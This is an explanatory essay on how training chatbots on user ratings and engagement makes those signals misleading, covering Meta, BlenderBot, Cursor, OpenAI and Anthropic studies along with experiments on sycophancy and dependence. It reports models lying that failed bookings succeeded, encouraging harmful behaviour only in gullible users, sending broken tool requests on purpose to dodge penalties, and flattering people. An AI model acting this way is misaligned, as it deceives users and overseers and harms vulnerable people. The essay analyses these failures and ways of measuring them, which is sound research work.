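OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to judge the result, so the ratings weren't an independent check. The same problem can arise with any signal used in training. Users' reactions are a proxy for the quality of answers, a measurable stand-in for something a developer can't measure directly, and every proxy is sometimes wrong. While nobody trains on the proxy, its errors are mostly unrelated to the differences between versions. For example, some users will press thumbs-down on a correct answer, but about as often with the old version as with the new one.

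Training on user feedback teaches the model to give more answers that users like, both good and bad, so a high rating becomes weaker evidence of quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote its usual wording in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### An example with two features

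Suppose that answers differ only in helpfulness (h) and agreeableness (a), where a negative a means that the answer challenges the user. A model can't have unlimited amounts of both, so h² + a² = 1. True quality (Q) and user feedback (F) are:

Q = h − 0.5a

F = 0.8h + 0.6a

Helpfulness raises both feedback and quality, but agreeableness raises feedback and lowers quality. The table shows how a model changes over five versions as it is trained on feedback.

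| Version | h | a | Feedback (F) | Quality (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Feedback and quality rise together up to version 3. From version 3 to version 5, feedback rises from 0.45 to 1.00 while quality falls from 1.12 to 0.50. A developer who saw only the feedback would conclude that the chatbot had improved four times in a row.

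The same feedback could have been a good monitor if the developer hadn't trained on it. Drop the limit on h and a, and suppose that updates change the two features by small, unrelated amounts. Then:

covariance of F and Q = 0.8 × (variance of h) − 0.3 × (variance of a)

If the standard deviation of h is three times that of a, the correlation between feedback and quality is about 0.9. If the two vary equally, it is about 0.4. If a varies three times as much as h, it is about −0.5, so answers with better feedback are usually worse. Training on feedback creates differences in agreeableness (a), and feedback is a misleading measure of quality for those differences.

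### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta studied the same signal before and after training on it. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because they correlated with users coming back. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

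They trained a reward model to predict hearts on a million examples, raising the share with a heart from the usual 0.1% to 10%. Then they had the reward model score ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would be useful.

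They then trained three versions with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, varying only the weight on the heart score.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
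| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because this type of reward model has no natural zero, so only differences between its scores are meaningful. If the scores are on the model's original scale, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure would be about 52%. The helpfulness score was also one of the training rewards, so it isn't an independent check, and the real loss could be larger.

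The rise in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without delivering what the score is meant to measure. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use hearts as a warm goodbye. The models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

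The increased use of "bye" was easy to spot, but it explains little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice as many hearts, going from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise the total by only about 2%, so banning the word would have left most of the effect. Han and colleagues think that most of the change came from a more cheerful tone, and the gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. They also found the reward model poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so training on it did little to favor correct answers over cheerful wrong ones.

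### Using the heart score to approve releases

Han and colleagues argue that Meta can still use the heart score to block the release of any version that would get fewer hearts. The score can be computed quickly without exposing users to a bad version, and it predicted the results of ten earlier A/B tests well. They recommend using it only "in conjunction with" checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone.

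That is a reasonable use for models that Meta hasn't trained on hearts. For models trained on hearts, the gate would be nearly useless, since the aggressive version had the highest heart score of the three. The reward model correctly predicted that people would give that version more hearts. The weak point was the link between hearts and good answers, which the correlation of 0.95 doesn't measure.

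### Provoking replies and clicks

Two years earlier, researchers at Meta and New York University had found that other signals could make answers worse in different ways. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public Meta chatbot, to train classifiers that predicted how a user would respond to a reply. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and a classifier chose the highest-scoring one. The table shows some of the signals they tried. "Net preference" is the share of comparisons in which paid raters preferred the chosen reply, minus the share in which they preferred the ordinary chatbot's reply.

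| Signal the classifier predicted | Net preference | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User replies with 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| User replies with 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User replies joyfully with 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing the replies most likely to get any response produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provoking people often gets them to write back. The signal that combined joy and length halved the controversial messages. Pang and colleagues couldn't train a working classifier to predict how long the rest of the conversation would be, so the results cover only the user's next message.

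The rise from 17% to 24.5% isn't conclusive. If each figure comes from 200 replies, as the half-point steps suggest, a difference that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The fall to 8.5% is more convincing. But users could also reply joyfully to flattery, which Pang and colleagues didn't measure.

Rewarding a model for clicks can encourage it to invent details. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes phone notifications, which often get far more clicks when they mention a celebrity's name or a specific number. The team found that reinforcement learning could amplify this preference for names and numbers until the notifications contained false details. The team went back to training on examples and used the reward model only to choose between finished notifications.

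### How far a developer can push a proxy

Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows with the amount of optimization. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized a chatbot against the smaller models, and scored its answers with the large one. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

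They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the true score:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the distance between the optimized answers and the original ones, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n. The early gains depend on α, and β determines how quickly they disappear. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

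| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

More data lets a developer optimize further before the score falls, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data. Doubling the gain would therefore mean raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. They advise letting the model move away from its original answers only as far as the data support.

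In both studies, the model that labeled the data also defined what a good answer was, so the labels had no bias such as a preference for flattery. The studies measure only how badly a reward model can misjudge what its raters prefer. If Meta collected a thousand times as many hearts, it could predict more accurately which answers get hearts, but that would not make hearts a better measure of whether the answers were right.

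Meta ran into over-optimization in a live product too. Nie and colleagues report that the twelfth version of its social chat characters was the only one that didn't improve engagement after launch. Before release, Meta's reward model had rated the new version's answers better 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, when 50% to 65% was typical. On prompts from staff and contractors, it rated them better only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims for about 60% with a ceiling of 65%. The next three versions improved engagement again.

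### Learning which users to please

A model can also learn to behave badly only with the users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users over several rounds, collecting new feedback on the latest version each time.

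In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. They tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, and some wanted approval for things like drug use. When all of these users rewarded approval, the model learned to encourage them.

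The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, giving them background details that suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

Language models played all of the users, so the study shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often that happens in real products. The susceptible users may also have been unusually easy to recognize, although the result held when their descriptions didn't call them gullible. The researchers argue that their findings matter if even a small share of real users would reward harmful answers.

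This would be very hard to catch with ratings, even for a developer who looked at the susceptible users separately, because those users are happy with the answers and their ratings would show an improvement.

Standard tests didn't help much either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. When made to write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

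### Selection without training

As with GPT-4o, launching whichever candidate users like best can cause a weaker version of the same problem, even without any training on feedback. In the two-feature example, this improves quality on average only if the standard deviation of h among the candidates is more than about 0.6 times that of a. When a product is new, candidates may differ a lot in helpfulness, and choosing the most popular one works well. Later, they may be almost equally helpful and differ mainly in tone, and choosing by popularity would then tend to make the answers worse.

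Chance also affects which candidate wins, but it is less harmful than bias. If a measured improvement is the true improvement plus random error, and both follow a normal distribution centered on zero, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes:

expected true improvement = measured improvement × (variance of true improvements) ÷ (variance of true improvements + variance of errors)

If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's lead will be real. A candidate that wins partly by luck, as some of GitHub Copilot's may have, is still likely to be better than average. Random error can't explain why true scores eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. That decline requires errors that are related to the answers, as they are when users prefer flattery.

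Companies also train the software around the model on user behavior. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or one that reasons for longer. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals including how often users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. A drop in switching could then mean that the router was choosing better, or that it had learned when users will accept a quick, wrong answer. Of the three signals, only measured correctness can distinguish between these explanations.

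Training on a signal can improve the product and still make the signal harder to interpret. Cursor trained its code-completion model on whether programmers accept suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited because they got about as much useful code with fewer interruptions. But the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the model writes better code, because it could come entirely from making fewer doubtful suggestions.

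### Whether other rewards keep the bias in check

Companies don't train on user feedback alone, and defenders of the practice often argue that the other rewards keep the feedback from doing harm. The two-feature example shows how far this works. Suppose the developer also has a perfect measure of helpfulness and trains on a mixture of that measure and user feedback.

| What training rewards | h | a | Feedback (F) | Quality (Q) |
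|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Half feedback, half helpfulness | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| One-fifth feedback, four-fifths helpfulness | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Feedback minus agreeableness | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.12 |

The helpfulness measure limits the damage, but no mixture of hearts and helpfulness reaches the best quality, because neither penalizes agreeableness. Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted sum with a floor, so that hearts count only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. In the example, a floor of h = 0.95 gives about the same result as the half-and-half mixture. Only a penalty on agreeableness brings quality back to 1.12.

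OpenAI used something like this penalty for GPT-5. It added examples that would normally lead the model to agree too much and trained it not to. In OpenAI's own tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company noted that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction, as we would expect from the last row of the table.

The best evidence for combining many signals comes from Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 user behaviors, such as agreeing, complaining, having an insight or coming back within a few days. They used different combinations of these predictions to choose among candidate replies and tested the results on simulated users.

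Choosing replies only for user agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits achieved by combining all 26 signals. Combinations based on how users responded to the chatbot, such as agreeing or showing appreciation, also reduced signs of distress. But users were writing shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. Only the combination of all 26 signals increased positive feelings and appreciation without significantly changing distress or negative feelings.

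The same combination did worse as a reward in reinforcement learning. Replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much, and users agreed less, had fewer insights and disengaged more. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, launched a version trained with a cheaper method that learns from pairs of the model's existing answers, and more users came back in a live A/B test. Slingshot ran all of these tests on its own product, and the A/B test can't show whether people came back because they were getting better, though the researchers cite evidence that people who use Ash more tend to improve more.

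In the experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues mixed in existing safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, and the model still learned to encourage harmful behavior. It also scored better on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was shrinking. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in the travel example, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of traveling.

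Cursor's engineers argue that users themselves are a safeguard. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a model that cheats on a simulated test simply gets a higher score, while real programmers complain when their code doesn't work. They treat each attempt to game the reward as a bug report, and give two examples:

- Cursor had been discarding cases in which the model tried to use a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken request on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, and so avoided any penalty. Cursor started counting broken requests as failures.
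- The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

The argument is convincing for code, where Cursor gets feedback within an hour and a broken program is hard to overlook. It's much weaker for a chatbot that praises a bad business plan. Even at Cursor, engineers caught the second hack by monitoring the editing rate, not through complaints.

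### Keeping some signals out of training

The editing rate was useful because Cursor wasn't rewarding the model for it. A developer can deliberately keep a few signals out of training and check every new version against them.

Holding back some conversations from training can show whether a model has memorized its training data, but not whether the reward is wrong. Meta evaluated its chat characters on conversations it had not used for training, and the failed twelfth version still won 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts. The reward models judging those conversations had learned from the same kind of data as before.

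Like a guardrail metric, the held-out signal must also have different errors from the signal it checks, so thumbs-up ratings would be a poor check on a model trained on hearts. In the two-feature example, the score on a test of helpfulness alone would rise from 0.89 to 1.00 between versions 3 and 4, even though quality was already falling, and would not drop until version 5. A test of how often the model agrees with users who are wrong would show a problem immediately.

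Zhu and colleagues used a model to predict return visits from whole conversations. In 43 comparisons from 16 live experiments, it got the direction right 86% of the time when both it and the experiment showed a significant change. Because it was trained separately from the reward model, it should catch some of that model's errors. But replies chosen only for agreeing with the user also scored well on it, so it would probably miss flattery.

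Held-out signals gradually lose their independence as well. Suppose a test wrongly passes a flattering model 5% of the time. If a team tests 20 flattering candidates, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one passes. If the team then launches a candidate because it passed, it has selected on the test even though it never trained on it. To limit this, the team can use the held-out test only on finalists, record how many candidates it has been used on, and replace the questions from time to time.

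Holding signals back from training also has a drawback, because ratings are scarce and a signal good enough to serve as a check would probably be useful in training too. A company that wants quick gains in user satisfaction will be tempted to train on every signal it has.

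## Which harms do immediate satisfaction measures miss?

Even a signal that a developer keeps out of training can miss delayed and diffuse harms. Delayed harm appears after the user has rated the answer. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to write a message ending a relationship, give the draft a thumbs-up, send it, and regret it the next morning. Diffuse harm is too small for any one person to notice, or it falls on someone other than the user. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right to shout at his sister, he may rate the answer highly and never apologize, but his sister doesn't get to rate it.

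### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions compared users' ratings with signs of this kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* looks for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. It covers three forms:

- Reality distortion: the chatbot confirms an unfounded belief, such as that the government is following the user.
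- Value judgment distortion: the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending the chatbot's romantic messages word for word.

The researchers started with 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each form of harm in the rest, on a four-level scale from none to severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user writing "I should have listened to my own intuition".

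When the researchers checked this method against human labels, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as mild still counts as agreement. The first filter missed just over 10% of the moderate and severe cases, so the true rates may be slightly higher than the reported ones.

| What Claude Opus 4.5 found | Share of conversations | Per million conversations |
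|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 760 |
| Signs that reality distortion had happened | 0.048% | 480 |
| Signs that action distortion had happened | 0.018% | 180 |
| Signs that value judgment distortion had happened | None found | – |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some form, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company's average rating therefore mostly reflects conversations where this problem is rare.

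The researchers checked how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions, all rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the average for the whole sample.

| Form of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Above average | Well below average |
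| Action | Above average | Well below average |

People still tended to approve of the chatbot after it had helped them believe something false. In the December conversations, some had ended relationships or canceled subscriptions because of these beliefs, and most kept believing them.

The low ratings for distorted judgments and actions are weak evidence that ratings catch this harm. Opus could usually detect it only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed regret, so the group consists largely of people who had already complained. Someone who regretted sending a message but never reopened the chat would still be counted as "potential" harm, perhaps with a thumbs-up. For the same reason, the researchers consider their counts of actual harm a likely lower bound.

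The comparison is correlational. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which answer pleased the user, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. The pattern held in every topic, so popular topics probably don't explain it. Conversation length might explain some of it, because many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike a chatbot's answers probably don't stay that long.

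Disempowerment potential also doesn't always lead to harm, as one of the paper's examples shows. A tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers gave 0.84 to a reply that ordered the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.14 to one that gave similar advice but left the choice to the user. The paper counts the first reply as supporting disempowerment, though many people would be grateful for it.

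That example came from a test of whether preference models discourage disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, and a preference model chose among them. Its choices hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. So the preference model didn't favor these answers as users' ratings did, but using it wouldn't have corrected the problem either.

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. One possible reason is that Claude had improved and made fewer basic mistakes, so people had fewer to complain about and emotional conversations made up more of the ratings. A harmful update could cause the same rise, so a developer can't tell from the trend alone whether the model improved or became more harmful.

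### What flattering advice does to other people

An experiment can test whether the chatbot causes the harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments that Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either an answer that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had.

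In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, person or AI as author (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
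|---|---|---|---|
| How right the participant felt | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read the critical answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. If a company ran the same comparison as an A/B test and measured only quality ratings and return visits, the flattering version would score higher, and the company would miss the harm to people waiting for an apology.

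Labeling who wrote the answer didn't reduce its influence. People trusted the answer less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their judgment just as much. A drop in trust ratings therefore doesn't mean that users are less influenced by the advice.

The experiments compared an AI that approved of people's behavior with one that condemned it, with no neutral version, so some of the gap may come from the critical version making people feel guiltier than they should. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version is hard to design because people often took "neutral" answers as approval. The conflicts in the live chats were ambiguous and nobody had established who was at fault, so being less willing to apologize wasn't always a mistake. The researchers measured intentions minutes after the conversation, not whether people made up.

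Still, the live chats are close to what chatbot companies test. The flattering version sided with users about as often as leading commercial models did.

### Heavy use and well-being

Loneliness and dependence develop over weeks, so a single conversation can't show them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or their own choice).

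People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialized less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The analysis adjusted for their starting scores on each measure. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used ChatGPT, so those who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to it more. Use was also fairly light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day overall and about 28 minutes for the most active participant, so the trial provides little evidence about people who chat for hours.

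On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

The researchers did randomize whether people used text or one of two voices. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage faded with heavier use. But the expressive voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so holding time constant removes part of its effect.

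In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues solved some of these problems by precisely controlling the chatbot's manner. They adjusted the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions, from very cold to very warm, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

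After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A developer that measured engagement on the first day would have overestimated the lasting effect of warmth on engagement almost threefold.

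The warm versions also didn't make people healthier or less lonely after a month. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional-topics group did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations may have replaced something better without doing harm themselves.

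A small harm spread across many users is hard to see. Suppose emotional health follows a normal distribution and 10% of people score low enough to need help. Lowering everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations would raise that share to about 11.1%. Nobody could notice such a small change in their own life, but among 100 million users, about 1.1 million more would need help.

The evidence from 2026 is still mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and these users had less contact with other people. This was a survey, so it can't show which came first. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users who are becoming attached to them, cites some research linking companion chatbots to loneliness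 and other research in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

### Why retention can rise with dependence

Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may want a cigarette without enjoying it much. Ratings record how much users say they liked an answer, whereas return visits also reflect wanting.

Over the four-week trial, people found the warm chatbots less engaging but felt increasingly sad when conversations ended. This sadness rose in every group, but faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. People who had used the warm versions were also more interested in having an AI companion.

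Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as liking the chatbot less over time while wanting it more. They estimated that one more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional topics. These are early signs in volunteers who talked to the chatbot for a few minutes a day, not diagnoses of addiction.

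Dependence can therefore raise return visits even when most users like a chatbot less. Suppose that 100 people each visit a chatbot 10 times a month. After an update, 10 of them become dependent and visit 25 times, while the other 90 like it less and visit 9 times. Total visits rise from 1,000 to 1,060, so retention looks 6% better even though 90% of users come back less often. A developer that also checked the median would see it fall from 10 visits to 9.

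Dependence can also reinforce itself. If people who talk to a chatbot see their friends less, they may need the chatbot more the following month. Meta found that users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay, but that correlation can't show whether they stayed because the chatbot was useful or because they had come to need it.

Some users are dependent on a chatbot but satisfied with it, so neither their ratings nor their return visits would reveal a problem. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on companion chatbots that identified these "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use.

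### Measuring what happens later

The most direct solution is a longer experiment. Google faced a similar problem with advertising, where showing more ads earns more money at first. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) distinguishes the short-term effect seen during an experiment from the long-term effect after people have changed their behavior. It studies ad blindness, in which people become less inclined to look at or click on ads. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, explains that more ads lower the average quality, so people click less and come back less. Google found that showing fewer ads made less money at first but more later, and it halved the number of ads on phones.

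In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), the same researchers suggest that much of their method would work for other questions, such as how often people visit a website. A chatbot company could separate a change in its users from a change in its answers by giving everyone in a test the same version at the end. Suppose half the users spend three months with a flattering version and half with a plain one, and then everyone gets the plain one. If the first half still ask the chatbot to settle their arguments more often than the second half, the current version can't be the reason, because both groups now have it. The company would have to turn off saved memories, which carry over from one version to the next.

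Another approach is a holdout group, a set of users who don't receive any of the changes a company tests or launches. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep one to measure the combined effect of many experiments over a long period. For a chatbot company, this would mean running an old model for a year or more. That is hard to justify if an update fixes a safety fault, because the holdout group would go without the fix.

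A longer test also doesn't help if it counts only return visits, because dependence can increase them. The company would have to measure outcomes such as loneliness, contact with friends, or whether people stand by the decisions they made with the chatbot's help.

Companies that can't wait a year can use a surrogate, an early measure that predicts a later outcome. Doctors use blood pressure to predict strokes, for example. A surrogate works if the change affects the later outcome only through the surrogate. In the four-week trial, mood right after a conversation failed as a surrogate for well-being. The warm versions improved people's mood after each conversation, but the effect faded over the month and their emotional health ended up no better.

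A company can check whether a short-term measure reliably predicts a long-term outcome by looking at past experiments that measured both. Few such experiments exist for chatbots' effects on well-being. The trials by Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues each lasted four weeks, so neither can show what predicts a user's well-being after a year.

A follow-up survey is the simplest way to find out about delayed harm. The company could ask users a month later whether they took the advice and how it turned out. Many users probably do follow advice from a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a trial in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. In another experiment it cites, though, few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

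The main weakness of surveys is that many people don't reply. *Living with AI Companions* reached only 439 of its 1,182 original participants (37%) and used a statistical correction for the missing ones. Suppose 88 of the 439 (20%) had said they regretted following a chatbot's advice. The true figure for all participants could then be anywhere from 7%, if none of the missing people had regrets, to 70%, if all of them did. A correction can narrow that range only by making assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

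Surveys of users also miss harm to other people. A company can't easily contact the people affected, such as a user's sister, and trying would be intrusive. Experiments like those by Cheng and colleagues study this harm better, because volunteers agree to take part and researchers can examine what they write to the other person.

### Whether to overrule a satisfied user

Critics of this kind of measurement could call it paternalistic. Adults choose what to read, whom to ask for advice and how to spend their evenings. A company that overrules a user who says a chatbot helped is replacing the user's judgment with its own. The company may also be wrong about what is good for the user. For example, being less willing to apologize could be healthy for someone who has spent years apologizing to an abusive partner.

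*Who's in Charge?* takes this objection seriously, arguing that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself and that AI systems shouldn't replace people's values with a fixed set of good ones. It also considers the possibility that the higher ratings reflect a lasting human wish to defer, not just a short-term one.

Immediate satisfaction measures can miss the harm done when people get what they want in the moment but don't want overall. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a media platform that tries to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement. In the model, some users have long sessions that do them very little good. Changes to the platform can also raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit.

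A simplified example shows how this can happen with a chatbot. Suppose someone visits 10 times a month with one question each time. A good answer is worth 3 points to them, and we subtract 1 point for the time each message takes. The company then starts ending each answer with a flattering remark or a teasing question, which sometimes leads the user to send another message of no value. If that happens with probability q after each answer, the average visit has 1 ÷ (1 − q) messages.

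| Chance of being drawn in (q) | Messages per visit | Net value of a visit | Messages per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | +2 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | +1 | 20 |
| 60% | 2.5 | +0.5 | 25 |
| 75% | 4 | −1 | 0 (the user quits) |

The number of messages more than doubles while the value of a visit falls by three quarters. At 75%, the user would be better off not opening the chatbot, and stops using it. If the company had instead made every message worth 3 points, a four-message visit would be worth +8. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan conclude that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the content changed.

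On this view, a company can question a user's behavior without claiming to know better than the user, because it is asking which of the user's own preferences to follow. The user can help answer that later or with more information. For example, users might overrule their own thumbs-up by saying in June that they wish they hadn't taken advice they loved in March.

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. People who say in a survey that they should spend less time with a chatbot may be giving the answer they think sounds responsible, so a considered opinion isn't always more accurate than a click. The argument about paternalism also applies mainly to harm that users do to themselves. A man can decide that he is happy with flattering advice, but the advice may still have been bad for his sister.

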